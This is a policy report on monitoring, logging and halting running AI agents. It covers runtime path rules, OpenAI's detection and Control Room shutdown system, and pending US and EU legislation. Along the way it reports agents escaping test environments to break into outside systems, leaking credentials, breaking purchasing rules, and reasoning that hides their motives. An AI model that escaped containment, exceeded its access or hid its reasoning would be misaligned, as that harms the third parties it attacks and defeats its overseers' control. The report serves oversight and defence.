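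- the action the agent proposes to take next
- a shared record of relevant things that the organisation's other agents have done

The rule outputs the probability, from 0 to 1, that the proposed action would break it. The same inputs must produce the same output, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation later.

One rule that Kaptein and colleagues describe scores each outside message by the most sensitive data the agent has opened. Suppose a travel agency's agent is allowed to read customer files and email hotels. An email to a hotel scores 0 if the agent hasn't opened any files, and 0.8 if it has just read a passport file rated 8 out of 10 for sensitivity. The software can then let the email through, pause the agent and ask an employee, or block the email and end the task. The agency decides which scores lead to which response.

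The shared record covers cases that no single agent's path would reveal. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about a pending deal. An advisory agent reads about the deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they may breach the barrier between advisers and traders.

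#### Why permissions and instructions are not enough

Ordinary access control is a simpler version of the same idea. It checks only who the agent is and what type of action it proposes, not the path. The travel agency could take away the agent's email permission, but then the agent could not book hotels. If the agency leaves both permissions in place, access control cannot distinguish an email that books a hotel from one that leaks data.

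Written instructions to the agent are weaker still, because they make a forbidden action less likely but do not block it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. The instructions included an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers for large purchases, and these suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across all test conditions, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier when the instructions only stated the requirement. When they also mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed, it did so only 34% of the time. The assistants only recommended suppliers and could not attack anyone, but the result is a good reason not to treat an instruction as a safeguard.

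OpenAI similarly says that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours, days or weeks.

#### What path rules cannot do

Kaptein and colleagues present a concept without experimental results, and at least two of them work for Kyvvu, a company that makes software of this kind. The scores in Kyvvu's product reflect how serious a concern is and are not yet measured probabilities. Turning them into probabilities would require many records of agents' work in which people had marked the real violations, and not enough of these records exist.

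A company that keeps adding sensible rules could also stop its agents from doing useful work, because of how the software combines the rules' scores. It multiplies together the chances that each rule is *not* broken and subtracts the result from 1. Two rules with scores of 0.3 and 0.4 give 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 0.58. Twenty rules that each score only 0.05 give about 0.64, which might be enough to block the action. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each new rule for a while without enforcing it, to see what it would have blocked.

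The method also depends on every action passing through the checking software. In the Antigravity case, a rule against sending anything to an unknown address after opening credentials could have prevented the leak. OpenAI's agents would have been harder to stop this way, because they had already escaped an environment meant to contain them. A law should therefore not prescribe this particular method, but it could require a check outside the model before any consequential action, and require that the check take earlier actions into account.

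### Identity and permissions

The checking software has to identify which agent is acting. Kaptein and colleagues would have each organisation register its agents with an owner, a purpose, a list of tools and a digital fingerprint of the agent's definition. If anyone changes the instructions or tools, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the agent cannot start a task until the organisation registers the new version. A provider could also use these registrations as evidence when deciding whether a high-risk system has undergone a substantial modification. The registrations would not reveal changes caused by an agent's stored memories unless the fingerprint covered those too.

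*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules impose duties as well as granting permissions. One rule lets an agent install software on a company machine but requires it to notify the head of security afterwards. The system sets a deadline for the notice and raises the matter with someone else if the agent misses it. Another rule lets an agent export a regulated dataset only if it presents a credential from an issuer named in the rule. The system refuses any action the rules do not expressly permit, and it refuses every action if the checking software fails.

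In early measurements, Joshi and colleagues' prototype made each decision in under ten milliseconds. Checking every action therefore need not slow an agent noticeably, though the prototype only simulated verifying credentials. The researchers also cite an advisory in which American and allied cybersecurity agencies recommend checking an agent's permissions at each action, not only when it starts.

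An agent's permissions tend to grow after a company first sets them. Joshi and colleagues describe reports from financial firms where staff gradually relaxed an agent's approval requirements until it had the powers of a high-risk system but the supervision of a cautious pilot project. A monitoring duty could require a named person to approve each new permission in writing. NIST's project on agent identity may eventually supply a common format for these records, but companies do not need to wait for it.

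### What to record, and for how long

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, suggest four minimum records:

- when the agent started, paused and stopped
- what it did, including its use of tools
- what decisions it made and when it referred one to a person
- what people approved, corrected or overrode

Joshi and colleagues would also log which rule decided each request and which version of the rulebook was in force. To cover attacks on outsiders, the duty should also require logging the destination of every network connection and the credential the agent used. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were dealing with the same incident by comparing stolen credentials, and a searchable record might have let them do so sooner.

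*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) goes further and proposes recording an agent's goals and plans, so that a monitor can notice a change of direction before any harm occurs. Okamoto and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. The models mentioned the rule they were breaking in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so a monitor that read their explanations would have had a clue in most cases. But one model didn't mention the rule in 7.4% of its violations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also warned that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its motives accurately (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). Records of reasoning are useful evidence, but a law should not let them replace records of actions.

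The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs looks barely long enough for the incidents known so far. Researchers found the German wiki edits about two months after they ended, and publicly linked the RubyGems packages to OpenAI four months after the main attack. State-sponsored spies may go unnoticed for longer. But old logs are also a tempting target for thieves, because they contain copies of whatever the agent read. Kaptein and colleagues suggest separating the record of decisions from the content of each step. A law could, for example, require companies to keep the record of decisions for two years and the content for six months, with much tighter access to the content.

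### How quickly companies can already stop an agent

OpenAI has published unusually specific figures about its own monitoring, which show how much a company's practice can change in a few months. In March 2026, its system reviewed the work of internal coding agents only after a session had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*), so it could find an attack but not interrupt it.

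OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the Hugging Face break-in, describes a faster system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word fragment) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

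OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the four automated layers in place by October: probes of internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and a fuller automated investigation. People respond after that.

A separate system, Control Room, carries out the halt. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. The monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped, and the system refuses that job's next request for output from the model. The delay arises because some machines store permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room fails, all the jobs it covers lose access to the model until it recovers.

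On 18 November OpenAI published a broader overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*. A report on it by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), repeats the 35-second figure and adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

#### From suspicion to halt

The 35 seconds cover only the last step. If the alert and the human decision each take the full 30 minutes, a little over an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the halt. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, an agent could take roughly 145 to 180 actions in that time. A halt at that point would still be a great improvement on an intrusion that lasted for days, but it would not help in the Antigravity case, where the leak took one short session. A monitoring duty therefore also needs rules that block an action before it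 happens.

The figures also apply only to OpenAI's research work. 凤凰网 reports that the company's services for customers run on separate infrastructure with their own shutdown arrangements, so the 35-second figure does not apply to agents that customers use.

#### Pausing by default

For a legislator, the most useful part of OpenAI's procedure is the rule that staff must pause any activity they cannot clear. Gardhouse and colleagues object to emergency switches because someone has to specify the triggers in advance, which is difficult when agents do unexpected things. A default pause partly answers this objection, because staff must pause when they cannot explain an alert, even if they do not recognise the type of attack. Under the August procedure, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had to show that the alert of 27 June was false, not just know which test had set it off.

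A law could combine this default with a short list of events that automatically stop an agent, such as using a credential that nobody gave it, entering an outsider's system without permission, or taking control of the system meant to contain it. For everything else, a named person on duty would need the authority to pause the agent without asking a manager. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code of Practice does not discuss model-level emergency stops, so even its signatories have no such list to follow.

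Companies can also weaken their voluntary systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some of the company's internal practices go beyond what current law requires. OpenAI could probably lengthen its deadlines without breaking any of the laws discussed so far, unless it had written those deadlines into a safety framework that California requires it to follow.

### Who checks the monitoring

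A monitoring system that looks good on paper can still miss attacks. OpenAI tests its own system with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its internal traffic. An outside auditor could run a similar test by staging a harmless break-in, without telling staff when to expect it, and timing how long the company takes to notice and stop it. Regulators could then compare these times between companies. None of the laws discussed so far clearly requires such a test.

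Auditors also need to trust the records. Because Kaptein and colleagues' rules always produce the same decision from the same inputs, an auditor with the full record can check whether the software decided correctly. Joshi and colleagues' prototype adds new log entries without overwriting old ones, but they acknowledge that the log could be altered without detection. A company could solve this by regularly sending copies to someone else. The law would also have to guarantee auditors' access, since OpenAI reportedly limited what the outside groups could examine after the Hugging Face break-in.

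A good result would not stay valid for long, because a newer model may defeat controls that held against older ones. OpenAI describes a model that got around the limits of its test environment after about an hour, while earlier models had given up. Auditors would therefore have to repeat the test with each major new model.

### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company hosts a million agent sessions a month, 10 of them malicious, and its monitor catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor will detect 9 or 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its alarms will be false.

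If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the company needs about 500 hours of work a month, or three full-time employees. A large laboratory can easily afford that. The greater danger is that employees get used to dismissing alarms and dismiss real ones too.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. This is why layered systems like OpenAI's are attractive. However, the calculation assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes, and two checks built on similar models probably share some.

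The figures also depend heavily on where the monitor is used. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 tests of hacking ability and agents escape in 10 of them. The same monitor, without a second check, would raise about 10 false alarms and catch 9 or 10 of the escapes. A duty to pause after every unexplained alarm is therefore much easier to justify for a laboratory's dangerous tests than for ordinary customers' use.

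For customers, the response should depend on how much harm an interruption would do. Pausing 1,000 programming sessions out of a million for half an hour is a nuisance, but halting an agent that is defending a hospital's network could leave the hospital open to attack. In such cases, the software should block the suspicious action and let the rest of the work continue while someone investigates.

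### Privacy and confidentiality

A duty to monitor agents would have to state expressly what monitoring it permits, because privacy law may otherwise restrict it. An agent that manages someone's inbox reads messages from people who never agreed to be monitored. The logs of a law firm's agent may contain clients' secrets, and those of a journalist's agent may identify sources. EU data protection law requires companies to limit what personal data they collect and how long they keep it. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally forbids outsiders to intercept or store private communications without the users' consent, but it mainly concerns telecoms and messaging services, so it is unclear whether it applies to companies that monitor agents.

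Much of the monitoring does not require keeping the content. Joshi and colleagues' system logs the names of data fields but not their values, so a record can show that an agent sent a passport number without revealing the number. A path rule needs only the facts that a file was sensitive and that the next message was going outside. Automated checks can review sessions first, so people need to read one only after an alarm.

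In the illustration above, employees would still open about 1,000 innocent customers' sessions every month to find 9 or 10 attacks. A more accurate monitor would improve privacy because employees would open fewer of these sessions. The law could limit the remaining intrusion by requiring companies to record who opened each session and why, and by forbidding them to use what they find for advertising or training models.

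### The cost for small firms

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between types of work. A firm that spends €1,000 a month on agents might accept another €200 for monitoring. Human monitoring costs far more, because keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least four full-time employees, which may be more than a travel agency's entire staff.

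The duty should cover small firms, even though exempting them would be simpler, because their agents can attack a stranger's server as easily as a large company's can. It should divide the work between the firm and the agent's provider. The provider would supply the checking software with safe limits switched on and watch for patterns across all its customers. The small firm would have to leave those limits in place, name a contact, and respond to alerts during working hours. At night the software would pause the agent automatically. A travel agency can tolerate a booking agent that stops until morning, but a hospital that depends on an agent overnight should have someone available to supervise it.

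This arrangement would make small firms more dependent on their providers, and providers would pass on some of the cost. It would still be cheaper than having thousands of firms build their own monitoring.

### Concentrated surveillance

If model makers have to monitor their customers, a few mostly American companies will see a great deal of what other businesses, hospitals and governments do. Those companies might misuse that knowledge, thieves might steal it, and governments might demand it. These risks would grow if the law required all logs to go to a single authority.

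The best protection is to leave detailed records with the organisation that runs the agent. The model maker would look for signs of serious misuse in its own traffic and share technical warnings, such as the address a hijacked agent sent data to, but not the surrounding conversation. Gardhouse and colleagues would like the AI Office or another central body to pool key information that companies already collect under the AI Act. This could be done with warnings and incident reports, without the authority holding everyone's sessions.

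Keeping customers' records separate makes some attacks harder to detect. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign because it could see the activity as a whole, which none of the thirty targets could. A model maker therefore needs some ability to search across its customers' records, but the law can limit this to automated searches for defined kinds of serious misuse.

### Moving to open-weight models

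A monitoring duty might also push users towards models that no developer can monitor. Some users, such as a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines, would have good reasons to choose one. A duty attached to running an agent would still apply to that hospital, whoever made the model. The hospital would have to check its agent's actions and keep records, but it would not have to send those records to the developer.

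A duty to monitor would achieve nothing in the open-weight case, because the only person who could monitor the agent is the criminal, who would ignore the duty. The hospital would have to rely on its own defences. If many criminals moved from hosted to open-weight models, model makers would also detect fewer campaigns like the one in the espionage case. How many would move depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

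This objection is strongest against relying on model makers to catch criminals, and much weaker against monitoring hijacked agents and internal tests. The programmer in the Antigravity case and the staff at OpenAI were not trying to avoid supervision, and a duty to monitor would have applied to the companies they worked for.

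## Proposed laws and what each would change

None of the main pending bills seems to contain all seven elements of that monitoring duty, but several would add something current law lacks, such as an express power to halt a running model. Many of the ideas date from a California bill that never became law.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and some versions of them that were expensive to modify. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down promptly and state in writing when it would do so. From 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

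The bill's reporting rule was broader than California's current one. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of grave harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The listed incidents included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. Both had arguably happened at OpenAI by 26 May 2026, so OpenAI might have had to report them by the end of that month, six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that an unplanned internet connection did not demonstrably increase the risk of grave harm.

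The shutdown rule would probably have changed less, because OpenAI could already stop its test runs and its staff chose not to.

Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that companies should take basic precautions before a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Some opponents wanted Congress to set the rules. Others feared that companies would stop publishing open-weight models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. The final text partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled.

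Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a model whether or not it was used in a risky setting. The open-weight case supports his first point, since an agent only has to get past the defences of the hospital it attacks. But that is a reason to cover more models, yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

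Newsom also convened a group of experts, whose "trust, but verify" approach shaped SB 53, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53 kept the idea of a written safety framework but dropped the shutdown capability and the compulsory audit. It also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident.

#### New York

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that listed nearly the same incidents as SB 1047, but the final text replaced that list with California's narrower definition. A legislator who wants reports of near misses could start from the June list.

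Two other New York bills from 2025 cover audits and liability but have little to do with break-ins. The New York AI Act would require independent audits of systems that make important decisions about people, and would let people sue over violations. It mainly addresses discrimination, so it fits a recruitment agent that ranks applicants unfairly much better than one that leaks their files. The other bill would make companies liable for harm from misleading information that a chatbot gives its users, so it would not help someone whose server an agent attacks. Bills that have not passed lapse when the legislature's two-year session ends this month.

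### Three bills in Congress

Until recently, proposals for frontier AI mostly called for companies to write and publish safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on that approach. Three federal proposals now go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

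| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Main power or duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Revised version has no formal Republican co-lead |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release | Newly introduced |
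| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, power to block release, emergency halt orders and liability | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

#### FRONTIER

Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. It grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, including those used in later substantial modifications.

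That version also covered incident reporting. Under it, federally licensed private organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the developer followed the framework. Another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, explains that the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one it used only internally. OpenAI's prototype would therefore not have been excluded because it was never on the market. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, says the power is for imminent catastrophic risks. If "catastrophic" is as narrow here as in California's law, the theft of test answers would not qualify.

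The Hugging Face break-in quickly led to calls for changes. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment to the bill. Rules on how laboratories isolate and supervise their tests would have helped more at OpenAI than another check on finished models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry listed the original bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

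#### MONITOR and SAFE

MONITOR would license advanced models, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In September, Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Such a monitor could notice an escape that a test of the finished model would miss, if the job included watching experiments as well as reviewing products.

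The SAFE draft goes furthest, as it would have government evaluators test models before a company deploys them internally as well as before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

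SAFE would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a way to ban fully automated AI research. The same power could arguably support a rule on who must watch an agent during a hacking test. That would be closer to a duty that applies while an agent is running than anything else in the three bills.

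SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary the emergency power almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. If the three proposals don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Approval does not watch a running agent

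The strongest power in MONITOR is the licence to release a model. But like any certificate, a licence describes the model at one moment, so someone else still has to watch the agent and stop it.

A rule about release also would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype. SAFE's tests before internal deployment come closer to covering it, but like the Code of Practice, they might encourage more of the tests that agents escape from, unless the law also set rules on containment. However, a government evaluator working at OpenAI in June might have learned of the agents' earlier escapes and told someone outside the company.

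The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one framework's requirement for testing before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch, since there are about five leading laboratories. This supports SAFE's design, if Congress pays for the staff.

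### An order to shut a model down

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, deals more directly with running systems. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from hosted AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to stop a system's output, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

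The department's Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill would also require companies to report covered incidents within 15 days, which is no faster than California's law.

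The bill defines a covered incident much more broadly than California does. Its definition includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum amount of damage. This seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in, except that the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Under the bill, red-teaming (testing that tries to expose a system's flaws) must take place in a controlled environment, so the exception for it arguably does not cover an agent that has escaped. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a structured test throughout.

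The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, which may explain the wording. The bill would apply better to the break-in if the exception ended once an agent left its test environment.

Two other problems would remain. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an attack might avoid a penalty by repairing it within that time. The Secretary also has to know which company to order, and in July it took nine days to identify the company.

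The idea has support in both parties. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

### Liability without a guilty mind

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This might help victims such as Hugging Face. How much it would help depends partly on whether the victim must prove carelessness and whether staff time and lost business count as damage.

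What the law covers also depends on whose intention counts. The spies in the espionage case intended their attacks, but Anthropic did not. If only the developer's intention matters, Anthropic might owe compensation to every organisation the spies entered, and the publisher in the open-weight case might owe it to the hospital. That would give developers a strong reason to prevent misuse, but it might also stop them from publishing open-weight models. A narrower rule could cover only actions that neither the developer nor the user intended. It would still include the Hugging Face break-in, but Congress would have to decide separately whether to cover hijacking, where an outsider intended the harm.

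*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have instead considered a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. A victim would normally still have to show that the company was careless, as in an ordinary negligence claim.

### Proposals for the EU

No pending EU bill appears to add duties specific to running agents. The AI Act lets the AI Office encourage a revision of the Code of Practice, but the office does not seem to have announced one that deals with agents. The Commission's published position on agents is still preliminary. The most detailed proposals come from researchers.

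Gardhouse and Oueslati want to add detail to the existing law through technical standards that explain how a provider of an autonomous high-risk agent can meet the Act's duty of human oversight. They think the Act relies too much on human attention and too little on automated logging and anomaly detection. A standard that specified both would turn the general duty into specific features that providers have to build, but it would help only with high-risk agents and not before December 2027.

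They want the AI Office to tell makers of systemic-risk models which uses of those models in agents are foreseeable and what counts as adequate protection against loss of control. This could take effect much sooner, because Article 55 already applies. For example, the office could say that it expects these companies to monitor agents live during hacking tests. Guidance would not bind a court, but companies would know what the office meant to enforce.

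In a paper for the research centre Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak propose new duties for organisations that use agents. In critical sectors, these organisations would have to meet minimum runtime security requirements, including monitoring, logs of agents' actions, limits on what agents may do, and ways to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. They also cite security researcher Simon Willison's warning about agents that can read private data, take in material from the open internet and send messages out. A runtime rule could forbid an agent from doing all three without a further check. The agent in the Antigravity case could do all three, and removing any one of these abilities would have prevented the leak.

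They also propose rules for the services that attackers depend on. These would cover who may have high-risk access to models and computing power, how providers detect suspicious use, and who has legal authority to cut off a hostile user's computing, hosting and payments. They suggest shared channels for reporting unusual behaviour by agents, with ENISA coordinating national response teams. Such a channel might have linked RubyGems' reports of a strange attack to later ones from Hugging Face, even while nobody knew who was behind either attack.

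### The proposals and the four cases

The table shows the most that each proposal would plausibly have done if it had been in force at the time and the companies' models had met its thresholds.

| Proposal | Espionage case | Antigravity case | Hugging Face case | Open-weight case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly audit; ability to shut the model down | Little | Possible report in May; written shutdown conditions | Duties before publication |
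| FRONTIER | Outside review of Anthropic's safeguards | Little | Emergency order under the July text, if the risk was catastrophic | Outside review before publication |
| MONITOR | Approval before release | Approval before release | No approval needed for an unreleased prototype | Approval before publication |
| SAFE | Tests before release; perhaps liability | Tests before release; perhaps liability | Evaluators on site; halt order; liability | Tests before publication; perhaps liability |
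| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to suspend the spies' accounts | Ability to suspend the session, if someone noticed | Halt order, unless the testing exception applied | No effect on the criminal's copy |
| Gardhouse and Oueslati | Clearer duties on the model maker | Little, unless the agent was high-risk | Guidance on loss of control, if the Act covers internal tests | Clearer duties before publication |
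| Csernatoni and Pawlak | Detection of suspicious use; power to cut off the spies | Limits and logs for the employer's agent | Monitoring, if the rules covered laboratories | Little, because the criminal owned the machines |

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the clearest effect on a running model. It requires that the model can be stopped, but it doesn't specify who should monitor it. Csernatoni and Pawlak's proposals cover monitoring, but as recommendations they lack a bill's thresholds and deadlines. The Act and the proposals would complement each other, though they were written for different legal systems.

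### The case against new laws

New government powers over AI models could slow down defenders. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises concerns about businesses that depend on a model the government orders shut down. June's export controls showed the risk, because defenders also lost access to Mythos 5. Compulsory approval could have a similar effect if defenders had to wait months for a model that repairs software flaws while criminals used one they had already downloaded.

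This is a good argument against shutting down a whole model when stopping one account or test would be enough. The AI Kill Switch Act allows for that distinction. It would also require the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version.

Opponents also worry about the burden on small developers. The AI Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue threshold excludes nearly all of them, and few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations. The burden could still grow indirectly, because licensing is easier for companies with large legal departments and a liability rule without a revenue threshold could apply to a university or start-up that publishes a model. The European proposals are more demanding for small firms because they apply to anyone using an agent in a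 critical sector, possibly including a small clinic.

Another dispute is over whether Congress or the states should make the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports on the industry's campaign for a single federal law. Companies would prefer not to report the same incident to several states with different deadlines. But a weak federal law that displaced state rules could leave less protection than there is now. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law.

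A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress drew similar criticism after it leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

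The strongest argument for waiting to pass new laws is that authorities have barely used the existing ones. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a few weeks old. The AI Office's enforcement could show whether the AI Act covers internal tests, and the lawsuit could show whether a company's public promises about safety are enforceable. A legislature that acts now might also base its rules too closely on one laboratory's mistakes.

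The case for relying on existing law is stronger in Europe than in the United States. In Europe, the AI Office could settle several questions by enforcing Article 55. In the United States, enforcement would not give any official an express power to halt an agent, or require a laboratory to warn a company after the laboratory's agents broke into its systems.
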